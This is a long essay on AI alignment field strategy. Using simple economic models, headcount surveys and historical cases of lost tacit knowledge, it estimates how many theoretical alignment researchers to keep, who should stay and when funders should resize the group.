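MIRI's leaders once reasoned similarly. In an earlier comment, MIRI described its lines of research as not promising enough to bet heavily on but still "worth funding at all", given the importance of alignment and how little anyone knew about making progress. By 2024 they no longer thought this about agent foundations. They were campaigning for a pause, so they can hardly have decided that one would never come. A lower estimate of w better explains the change. Soares and Yudkowsky think that humanity should first enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people. On that view, a year of theory by today's researchers is worth little even during a pause, and if w is 1, the option is worth keeping only if p exceeds 60%.

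### What a newcomer can learn from papers

The value of d depends on how much of a theorist's knowledge survives on paper. Eisenstat's theory of condensation is a small test of this. In about forty pages of mathematics, he claims, roughly, that there is a right answer to which concepts a body of data contains, so any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on them. *Elementary Condensation* is by a reader who came across the paper and worked through it within a couple of weeks, so a stranger can evidently learn a finished theory from a paper.

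Extending a theory may take more contact with the theorist. Demski's *Condensation and Relevance* develops a few of Eisenstat's ideas further, and Demski says it came out of their conversations. He had already studied Eisenstat's paper closely enough to write a detailed review. He may not have needed the conversations, but he evidently still found them useful, and a newcomer would probably have more to ask.

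Gretta Duleba, who used to manage MIRI's communications team, now works with the alignment theorist John Wentworth. In *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, she says that he has many ideas he has "never properly written down or explained", and that writing them up is one of her tasks for the year. She expects the writing to occasionally expose a missing or slightly faulty piece, which would lead to new insights. Demski recorded most of the meetings of his 2025 project so that others could follow his thinking, but he dislikes listening to himself talk and found the editing hard, and only two videos were online by January 2026. This sort of knowledge can be written down or recorded, but theorists tend to put off doing so.

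A better test, which nobody seems to have run, would be to give several able mathematicians *Understanding Trust* without its sequel and ask them what is wrong with its assumptions and what they would do next. If most of them see that self-modification shouldn't be a special kind of action with certain effects, the paper has passed on some of its authors' judgement as well as their theorems. An AI model whose training data ended before the sequel appeared could take the same test for very little money.

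### Lost knowledge in weapons and mathematics

In the best-known study of how a technical field could lose its knowledge, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working with those who have it and can't easily put in writing. If design and testing stopped for long enough, and no new generation learned from the old, the weapons would in a limited sense be uninvented. People could invent them again, but it would take far more than reading the documents.

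Part of their evidence was how long the later programmes took. The United States tested its first bomb about three years after the Manhattan Project began. The Soviet Union took about four years from August 1945, although a spy had given it a detailed description of the American design. Britain took more than five years from its decision in 1947, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. This is suggestive, but making plutonium took up much of the time, and the later programmes would have had to build reactors even with experienced designers advising them.

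The United States later lost some knowledge of this kind by accident. It made a secret material called Fogbank for its warheads in the 1980s and needed more of it in the 2000s. Government auditors found in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process, and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. According to Los Alamos, engineers who tried to repeat the process failed at first because modern methods removed an impurity from one of the ingredients. The original makers hadn't known that the material needed that impurity.

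Theory is much easier to preserve than Fogbank, since any competent reader can check a published proof without a factory. The comparison fits best for the research that MIRI kept private from 2017 on. Most of it was never published, so outsiders have no papers to reconstruct it from, and the people who did it may remember less each year about why they abandoned one approach for another.

Mathematics has a closer parallel in the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The proof fills more than 10,000 pages by about 100 authors. Its leading figures announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but one part relied on a long unpublished manuscript that turned out to be unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004, in more than 1,000 pages. Other specialists have spent decades writing a shorter and more unified proof, in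 part because so few younger mathematicians know the original. Someone with only the published papers would have struggled to discover the gap. Agent foundations is far smaller, so a newcomer could read most of it, but it has many more half-finished arguments per theorem.

### The neural-network researchers who kept going

In the early 2000s, most machine-learning researchers preferred other statistical methods to neural networks. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a programme, led by Geoffrey Hinton, that brought together people who still believed in neural networks, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The programme reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train networks with many layers, and in 2012 he and two of his students worked on AlexNet, the image-recognition network.

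LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote in 2015 that researchers whom the Canadian institute CIFAR had brought together revived interest in deep networks around 2006. The three are hardly neutral, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland was also working on neural networks throughout those years. Deep learning might have arrived at about the same time without CIFAR's programme.

The programme preserved a group of people who believed in neural networks, knew how to train them and had taught students to do it. AlexNet did not use the 2006 training method, and succeeded largely because of a huge set of labelled images and fast graphics processors. But when data and processors improved, these people could use them at once. This is close to what the option-value formula assumes about a theory group.

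The parallel is weaker in other ways. CIFAR's researchers had university posts, so its money could pay for meetings and collaboration, while Demski has to raise his own salary. They could also find out within weeks whether a new network was any good by testing it on a benchmark, and agent foundations has no comparable test. People remember this programme because it succeeded, and a fair estimate of p would have to include the many small groups that kept unfashionable ideas going for decades with no such result.

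### The case for letting the group go

The strongest reason to think that d is small is that agent foundations is unusually well documented for such a young subject. Apart from MIRI's private work, the field's researchers have argued on public forums for years, so the record includes many of their objections, false starts and changes of mind as well as their results. Demski published a post every day in November 2025, many of them on ideas he had been meaning to write about for some time.

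AI systems could make that record much more useful. A newcomer can ask a model to explain an old argument, look for the post that refuted it and work out the missing steps in a proof. But AI agents have so far done poorly on open-ended research. AFFINE's organisers expect progress to depend on people who can find better questions, though they have a stake in that conclusion.

A new group might also find people easily, since many mathematicians now want to work on AI safety. These newcomers could even do better without the old group's assumptions. Richard Ngo, a researcher who taught at AFFINE, warned its organisers against persuading newcomers that alignment is extremely difficult, because that is a poor frame of mind for thinking up promising directions. He wanted newcomers to learn why the problem is interesting.

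Funding can also return quickly when teams are already in place. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution, a new alignment organisation, invites theorists to apply for well-paid jobs. The grant is nearly 900 times what AFFINE asked for to run its first seminar. Resolution's founders came mainly from two existing teams, the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to alignment. The funder could move fast because those teams existed. The grant is therefore good evidence that a theory group can expand quickly, but much weaker evidence that one can start from nothing. It is also unclear how much of the money will reach agent foundations.

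Theorists could instead write down what they know before they leave, including which approaches failed and why they abandoned them, which would take less work than keeping the group. In the example, notes that cut a year from the time needed to start a new group would be worth 0.25 × 1 × 4, or 1 unit, if the old group disbanded. If five theorists each spent a month on the notes, they would use less than half a year of work in total. Good notes would also weaken the case for keeping the group, because keeping it would then save only 1.5 years, and p would have to exceed 25% instead of 15%. But Duleba's task and Demski's unedited videos suggest that theorists seldom produce such notes unless somebody makes it their job.

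## How large a theory group to keep

If most theorists move to empirical work but some stay in theory, the field has to decide how many should stay. That depends partly on how many theorists there are now, which is hard to find out.

### How many theorists there are

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers about 70 lines of research and estimates how many full-time-equivalent researchers work on most of them. The estimates for eight of the nine core theoretical entries add up to between 14 and 73 people. The ninth, agent foundations, has only a list of eight names. The review estimates that more than 500 people work on improving models' behaviour by correcting their outputs, more than 100 on measuring what models can do, and more than 100 on attacking models to expose their faults. On these figures, theorists make up less than a tenth of the total and perhaps only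 2%.

The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and the same person can appear in several. Demski and Eisenstat, formerly of MIRI's theory team, each appear under agent foundations and another theoretical heading. The total also depends on what counts as theory. The review puts singular learning theory, which uses geometry to explain how networks learn, under interpretability, and adding that entry's 10 to 50 people would raise the range to 24–123. The review covers only the year to November 2025, and some of the theorists it counted at the UK AI Security Institute may since have moved to Resolution, the new alignment organisation.

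*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts 604 people in technical AI safety by employer, while another edition gives 620. Its table lists eight people at active agent foundations organisations and four at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), together about 2% of the total. It also lists ten at MIRI, whose technical work it treats as having ended in 2024. Counting by employer misses independent researchers such as Demski, so it overstates how many people were lost when that work ended. It also misses many academics. The table lists ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but one of the center's researchers put the true number at about 18.

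A few dozen seems a fair guess for how many theorists to keep. Arb Research thinks the field is growing by around 20% a year, so if a theory group stayed the same size, its share of the field would halve in just under four years, even if nobody left.

### How much money there is

Funders seldom separate theory from experiments in their totals. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists more than $500 million in AI safety grants for 2025 and roughly $1.8 billion expected for 2026, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving. The list counts some money twice, and many of its figures are guesses. For example, the $350 million expected from Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, comes from doubling its apparent total for the first half of the year.

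Only part of this money pays for alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is 13 times as large, so funding figures from even two years ago are a poor guide to what theorists could raise now.

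The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a fund supported by governments, companies and charities. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with £27 million available in total. The winners include economists studying how rules and incentives could shape an AI system's behaviour, and Stanford researchers trying to make the results of training more predictable. AISI arranged the project's research agenda roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, so it clearly wanted theorists to apply.

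UK AISI promised another round for the summer of 2026. By August it had closed applications and thought a similar programme unlikely that year, according to its *The Alignment Project*. A theorist who had left a job to prepare for that round would have had to look for funding elsewhere.

Theory about current models is easier to fund than agent foundations. Granted AI, a grants directory, describes a Coefficient Giving call that covers estimating rare misbehaviour, theory about what training tends to find, and conceptual work on the risks. The call favours research on language models or findings that would transfer to them. ARC's kind of work fits that description well, much better than a theorem about ideal agents would.

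### The best size in a simple model

Each additional theorist usually adds less than the one before, because the most promising problems go first and people begin to duplicate one another's work. A simple way to express this is to assume that n theorists together produce k√n units of value a year, where one unit is what an experienced experimenter produces in a year. Four times as many theorists then produce twice as much. If each theorist would otherwise produce c units in empirical work, the yearly gain from having the group is

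k√n − cn.

One more theorist adds about k/(2√n). The group should grow until that equals c, so the best size is

n = (k/2c)².

With k = 6 and c = 0.6, the best size is 25 theorists. The 25th adds 0.606 units, and a 26th would add 0.594, slightly less than the 0.6 that person would produce in experiments. The group produces 30 units, 15 more than its members would have produced in experiments.

If shorter timelines halve the value of theory, k, to 3, the best group size falls to 6.25, or about six people. That is a quarter of its previous size. Some theorists are still worth keeping because the first would add 3 units, five times what that person would produce in experiments.

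The cut to a quarter depends on the assumption that output rises with the square root of n. Halving k would leave about 40% of the group if output rose with the fourth root of n instead, and a sixteenth if it rose with n to the power of three-quarters.

Any group also has overhead that doesn't depend on its size, such as raising money, organising meetings and running a training programme. In the second case, the gain before overhead is 3.75 units. If overhead is 4 units a year, the best choice is to keep nobody. The table shows how the answer changes with k and c.

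| k | c | Best size | Gain before fixed cost | Gain after a fixed cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 25 | 15 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 6 | 3.75 | Negative, so keep nobody |
| 3 | 0.3 | 25 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 5 |

In the third row, cheap AI labour halves the value of both theory and an extra experimenter, and the best group size returns to 25. In the fourth row, theorists who moved to empirical work would be as productive as experienced experimenters.

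At the best group size, n, the gain always equals cn, which is what the members would have produced elsewhere. The smallest group worth keeping is therefore the fixed overhead divided by c, or five people if the overhead is 3 and c is 0.6. As theory loses value, the field should shrink the group gradually to five and then close it, rather than let it dwindle to one or two.

Small errors in group size matter little. If k is 6, a group of 16 or 36 gains 14.4 units, compared with 15 at the best size. Errors in estimating k matter much more. A group of 73, the top of Arb Research's range, would gain about 7.5 units if k is 6 but lose about 18 if k is 3.

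### What the model leaves out

The model treats theorists as interchangeable people working on one subject, but they disagree about which agenda is right. Suppose there are five agendas, each with k at 6, and only one will prove useful, but nobody knows which. The best total is then five people, one on each agenda, and the gain falls from 15 units to 3. If all five agendas would be useful in separate ways, the best total is 125, with 25 people on each. The right size for the group therefore depends on how the agendas are related, as well as on k and c.

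Theorists may not be able to settle this by talking. Arb Research quotes Demski describing a decade in which research partners began with a common project and then slowly drifted apart over "matters of taste". He and his colleagues later seemed to converge again, starting when he discussed one of his own talks with Garrabrant and found the conversation more directly relevant to his research than their earlier ones. A funder can't plan for this convergence, but it is more likely if people with rival agendas still talk to one another.

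The value of k should also include any help theorists give experimenters. If a better definition of deception made 700 experimenters 1% more productive, it would add 7 units a year, more than the six theorists in the smaller group would otherwise gain. An agenda that could do this deserves more people than its theorems alone would justify.

### Who should stay

The researchers who keep doing theory should be those who give up the least empirical output for each unit of theory they produce, and they may not be the best theorists. The table gives yearly figures for three invented researchers.

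| | Theory | Experiments | Experiments given up per unit of theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei | 3 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Ivan | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Tomas | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the target is 3 units of theory, keeping Mei in theory loses 2.4 units of experiments, while keeping Ivan and Tomas loses only 0.9. Mei should therefore be the one to move to empirical work, even though she is the best theorist of the three.

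This assumes that units of theory add up, which they may not. If only Mei can prove a result that the others' work depends on, Ivan and Tomas together can't replace her. If they are productive only because she checks their proofs, part of their output belongs in her theory column. The rule still applies once the figures include these effects, but including them could easily reverse the answer.

Turner and Hubinger could both write software before they left theory, so the field would have lost more by keeping them there than by keeping a logician who had never trained a model. Most theorists can only guess how productive they would be at experimental work until they try it, and a twelve-week trial would improve that guess.

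If no one plans who should move, the theorists with the best offers from AI companies will tend to leave first. This fits the rule only to the extent that the companies are paying for safety research. They also pay for work that makes models more capable, and someone very good at that work may have little to add to alignment experiments.

### What the group should do

A small group can't finish many theories, so it should concentrate on work that would be hard to restart. It needs at least two people on each agenda, because an agenda that only one person understands ends when that person leaves. For example, Arb Research lists only Demski under his main subject, AI that can modify itself. Six people could sustain three agendas, ideally ones that would fail for different reasons. ARC's conjecture that networks always have short explanations could be false without affecting a theory of how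 agents trust their successors.

The group should also write down its open problems so that outsiders or AI systems can take them up. A good statement includes the exact conjecture, the approaches that failed, and a result that would show that the whole line of work is mistaken. Levine's question about how long two programs must search for proofs before they cooperate is nearly in this form. For vaguer problems, most of the work is turning the worry into a precise question, and the group's best people should spend their time on that.

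Checking theoretical claims made by AI will probably take up more of the theory group's time each year. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in one day. Six people couldn't read that many alignment papers, but they could read a sample. If one paper in ten has a serious error, a random sample of 22 has a 90% chance of including at least one flawed paper, and finding one would be enough to warn people against relying on the rest. A sample with no errors wouldn't show that any particular unread paper is sound, so the group should always read the papers that a developer cites in a safety decision. A proof checker can verify the proofs, which leaves people to examine the definitions.

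The group also has to train new members to replace those who leave. If each of six members has a 20% chance of leaving each year, there is a 74% chance that at least one leaves, and the group has to recruit about one person a year to stay the same size. According to a review of the field's hiring needs in spring 2026, research fellowships were expected to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, but there were too few senior researchers to supervise them. At least one or two members therefore have to be good at teaching, even if somebody else would prove more theorems in their place. Programmes such as AFFINE's seminar can find candidates, but they can't replace years of working alongside an experienced theorist.

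### Keeping almost none

Someone who puts k at 3 or less and thinks a theory group has large fixed costs should close it. MIRI's leaders came to roughly this view of their own theory team. Cotra's claim that the vast majority of the remaining work is empirical also supports this view, although she made an exception for ARC.

One participant in the comments under *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026) went further, writing that AI capabilities are so far ahead that alignment seems unlikely to be solved in time even with a lot more resources. This is an argument for slowing AI down, and it counts against experiments as well as theory. Another participant, responding to that general outlook, wrote that there is a hard limit on how much people can slow AI by refusing to work on it, so the focus should be alignment.

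Closing the theory group would free few people for empirical work. If all of the 14 to 73 theorists counted by Arb Research joined the roughly 700 people in its three largest empirical entries, that workforce would grow by between 2% and 10%. Its output would grow by less, since most of the theorists would be beginners at empirical work. But the field would lose nearly everyone who could judge a theoretical claim made by a company or an AI system.

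### Keeping a small group

Christiano and Manheim both defend doing some theoretical work alongside empirical research. The option-value calculation for a group of five also supports this if there is at least a modest chance that the field will need theory and have time to use it.

But recommending "a small group" can also be a way to avoid a decision. The phrase fits the present number of theorists, whether that is 14 or 73, so people could use it to defend whatever already exists. Five people spread over five agendas would have the overhead of a group without the benefits, since nobody could check anyone else's proofs. Supporters of a small group have to say how many people it needs, how large its fixed overhead is, and which agendas to drop. On the model's figures, a group of fewer than five is hard to defend.

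### Expanding, and Kosoy's case

In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Vanessa Kosoy asks for money to hire a third researcher at CORAL, the group that works on her learning-theoretic agenda. She wants a mathematical theory of agents that would let people rigorously analyse the threat from unaligned AI and prove, under clear assumptions, that an alignment method works.

An ordinary Bayesian learner assumes that one of its hypotheses correctly describes the whole world. No real agent can hold such a hypothesis, because the world is larger than the agent. Kosoy's alternative, infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. For example, a hypothesis might be that every odd-numbered digit in a sequence is 1, with the even-numbered digits left open. An agent that learns this can rely on the odd digits and choose the action with the best worst case over the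 even ones.

Kosoy and her colleagues then try to prove limits on the agent's regret, which is how much less reward it gets while learning than it would have got had it known the right hypothesis from the start. If total regret over N decisions is at most √N, average regret per decision is at most 0.1 over the first 100 decisions and 0.01 over the first 10,000. Such a guarantee would hold even in worlds far too complicated for the agent to model fully, as a real AI system's world would be.

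Her case for expansion starts from the claim that successful governance only buys time. In a 2026 call for fellows, she wrote that her agenda is how to use that time. She considers the agenda the best remaining chance of solving the technical problem, and other agendas useful mostly where people can combine them with it. She also says that many parts of it are ready for people to work on in parallel. If so, extra theorists would duplicate one another's work less than the square root implies, and a larger group would be worth paying for. A typical fellow writes a more detailed or rigorous account of an existing idea, which would also make the agenda easier to hand over.

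Kosoy makes a stronger case that the field needs a plan for the time gained by a long pause than that the plan should be hers. Her theorems would apply to agents that learn in a specified way, and a company would still have to show that its trained network is such an agent. A long pause would also give ARC and the experimenters more time. Arb Research lists Matolcsi, who is very doubtful about ARC's plan, as a critic of Kosoy's agenda too.

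Kosoy's request for funding to hire a third researcher raised nothing on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to support. That isn't strong evidence against the work, since Arb Research lists UK AISI and Coefficient Giving among the funders of Kosoy's agenda and estimates that three people work on it.

A better argument for expansion doesn't depend on any one agenda. In the model, c is what a theorist would otherwise produce in alignment experiments. For a number theorist who would otherwise stay in number theory, c is zero. Recruiting such a person takes money and a mentor's time but doesn't reduce the number of experiments the field runs. The 800 applications to UK AISI and the professors whom Tsimerman's institute plans to host suggest that there are many possible recruits. Some of them could learn to run experiments instead, so c isn't zero for all of them, and the shortage of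 mentors limits how fast any group can grow. Even so, if the field wants more theory, it should recruit from outside before it holds on to theorists who would make good experimenters.

### When to change the size

A funder can review the group once a year against observations written down in advance. The most useful observations would change the estimates of k, c or the fixed cost.

| Observation | What the funder should do |
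|---|---|
| Governments agree on a pause of several years and can enforce it | Enlarge the group, since more of its work will finish in time |
| Experimenters change what they test because of the group's definitions | Enlarge the agenda that produced the definitions |
| Established alignment methods fail on a new model and nobody can explain why | Enlarge the agendas that bear on that failure |
| AI agents do most experiments well without extra human help | Enlarge the group if theory has kept more of its value |
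| Good experimental projects stop because they can't find staff | Move the theorists who give up the least theory |
| Nobody outside an agenda has used its results for two years | Shrink it, unless its theorists named a later date at the start |
| An AI model does as well without the agenda's notes as with them | Pay for better notes, and shrink the agenda if they don't help either |
| AI systems start to choose good definitions as well as prove theorems | Keep only enough people to check the results |
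| The last person able to train newcomers plans to leave | Hire a successor at once, or close the group and pay for a full record |

A funder who thinks k is equally likely to be 6 or 3 should use the average, 4.5, which gives a group of 14. That group gains 14 units a year if k is 6, only one less than a group of the ideal size, and 2.8 if k is 3. If k is 6, closing the group would forgo all 15 units a year until somebody had trained a new group.
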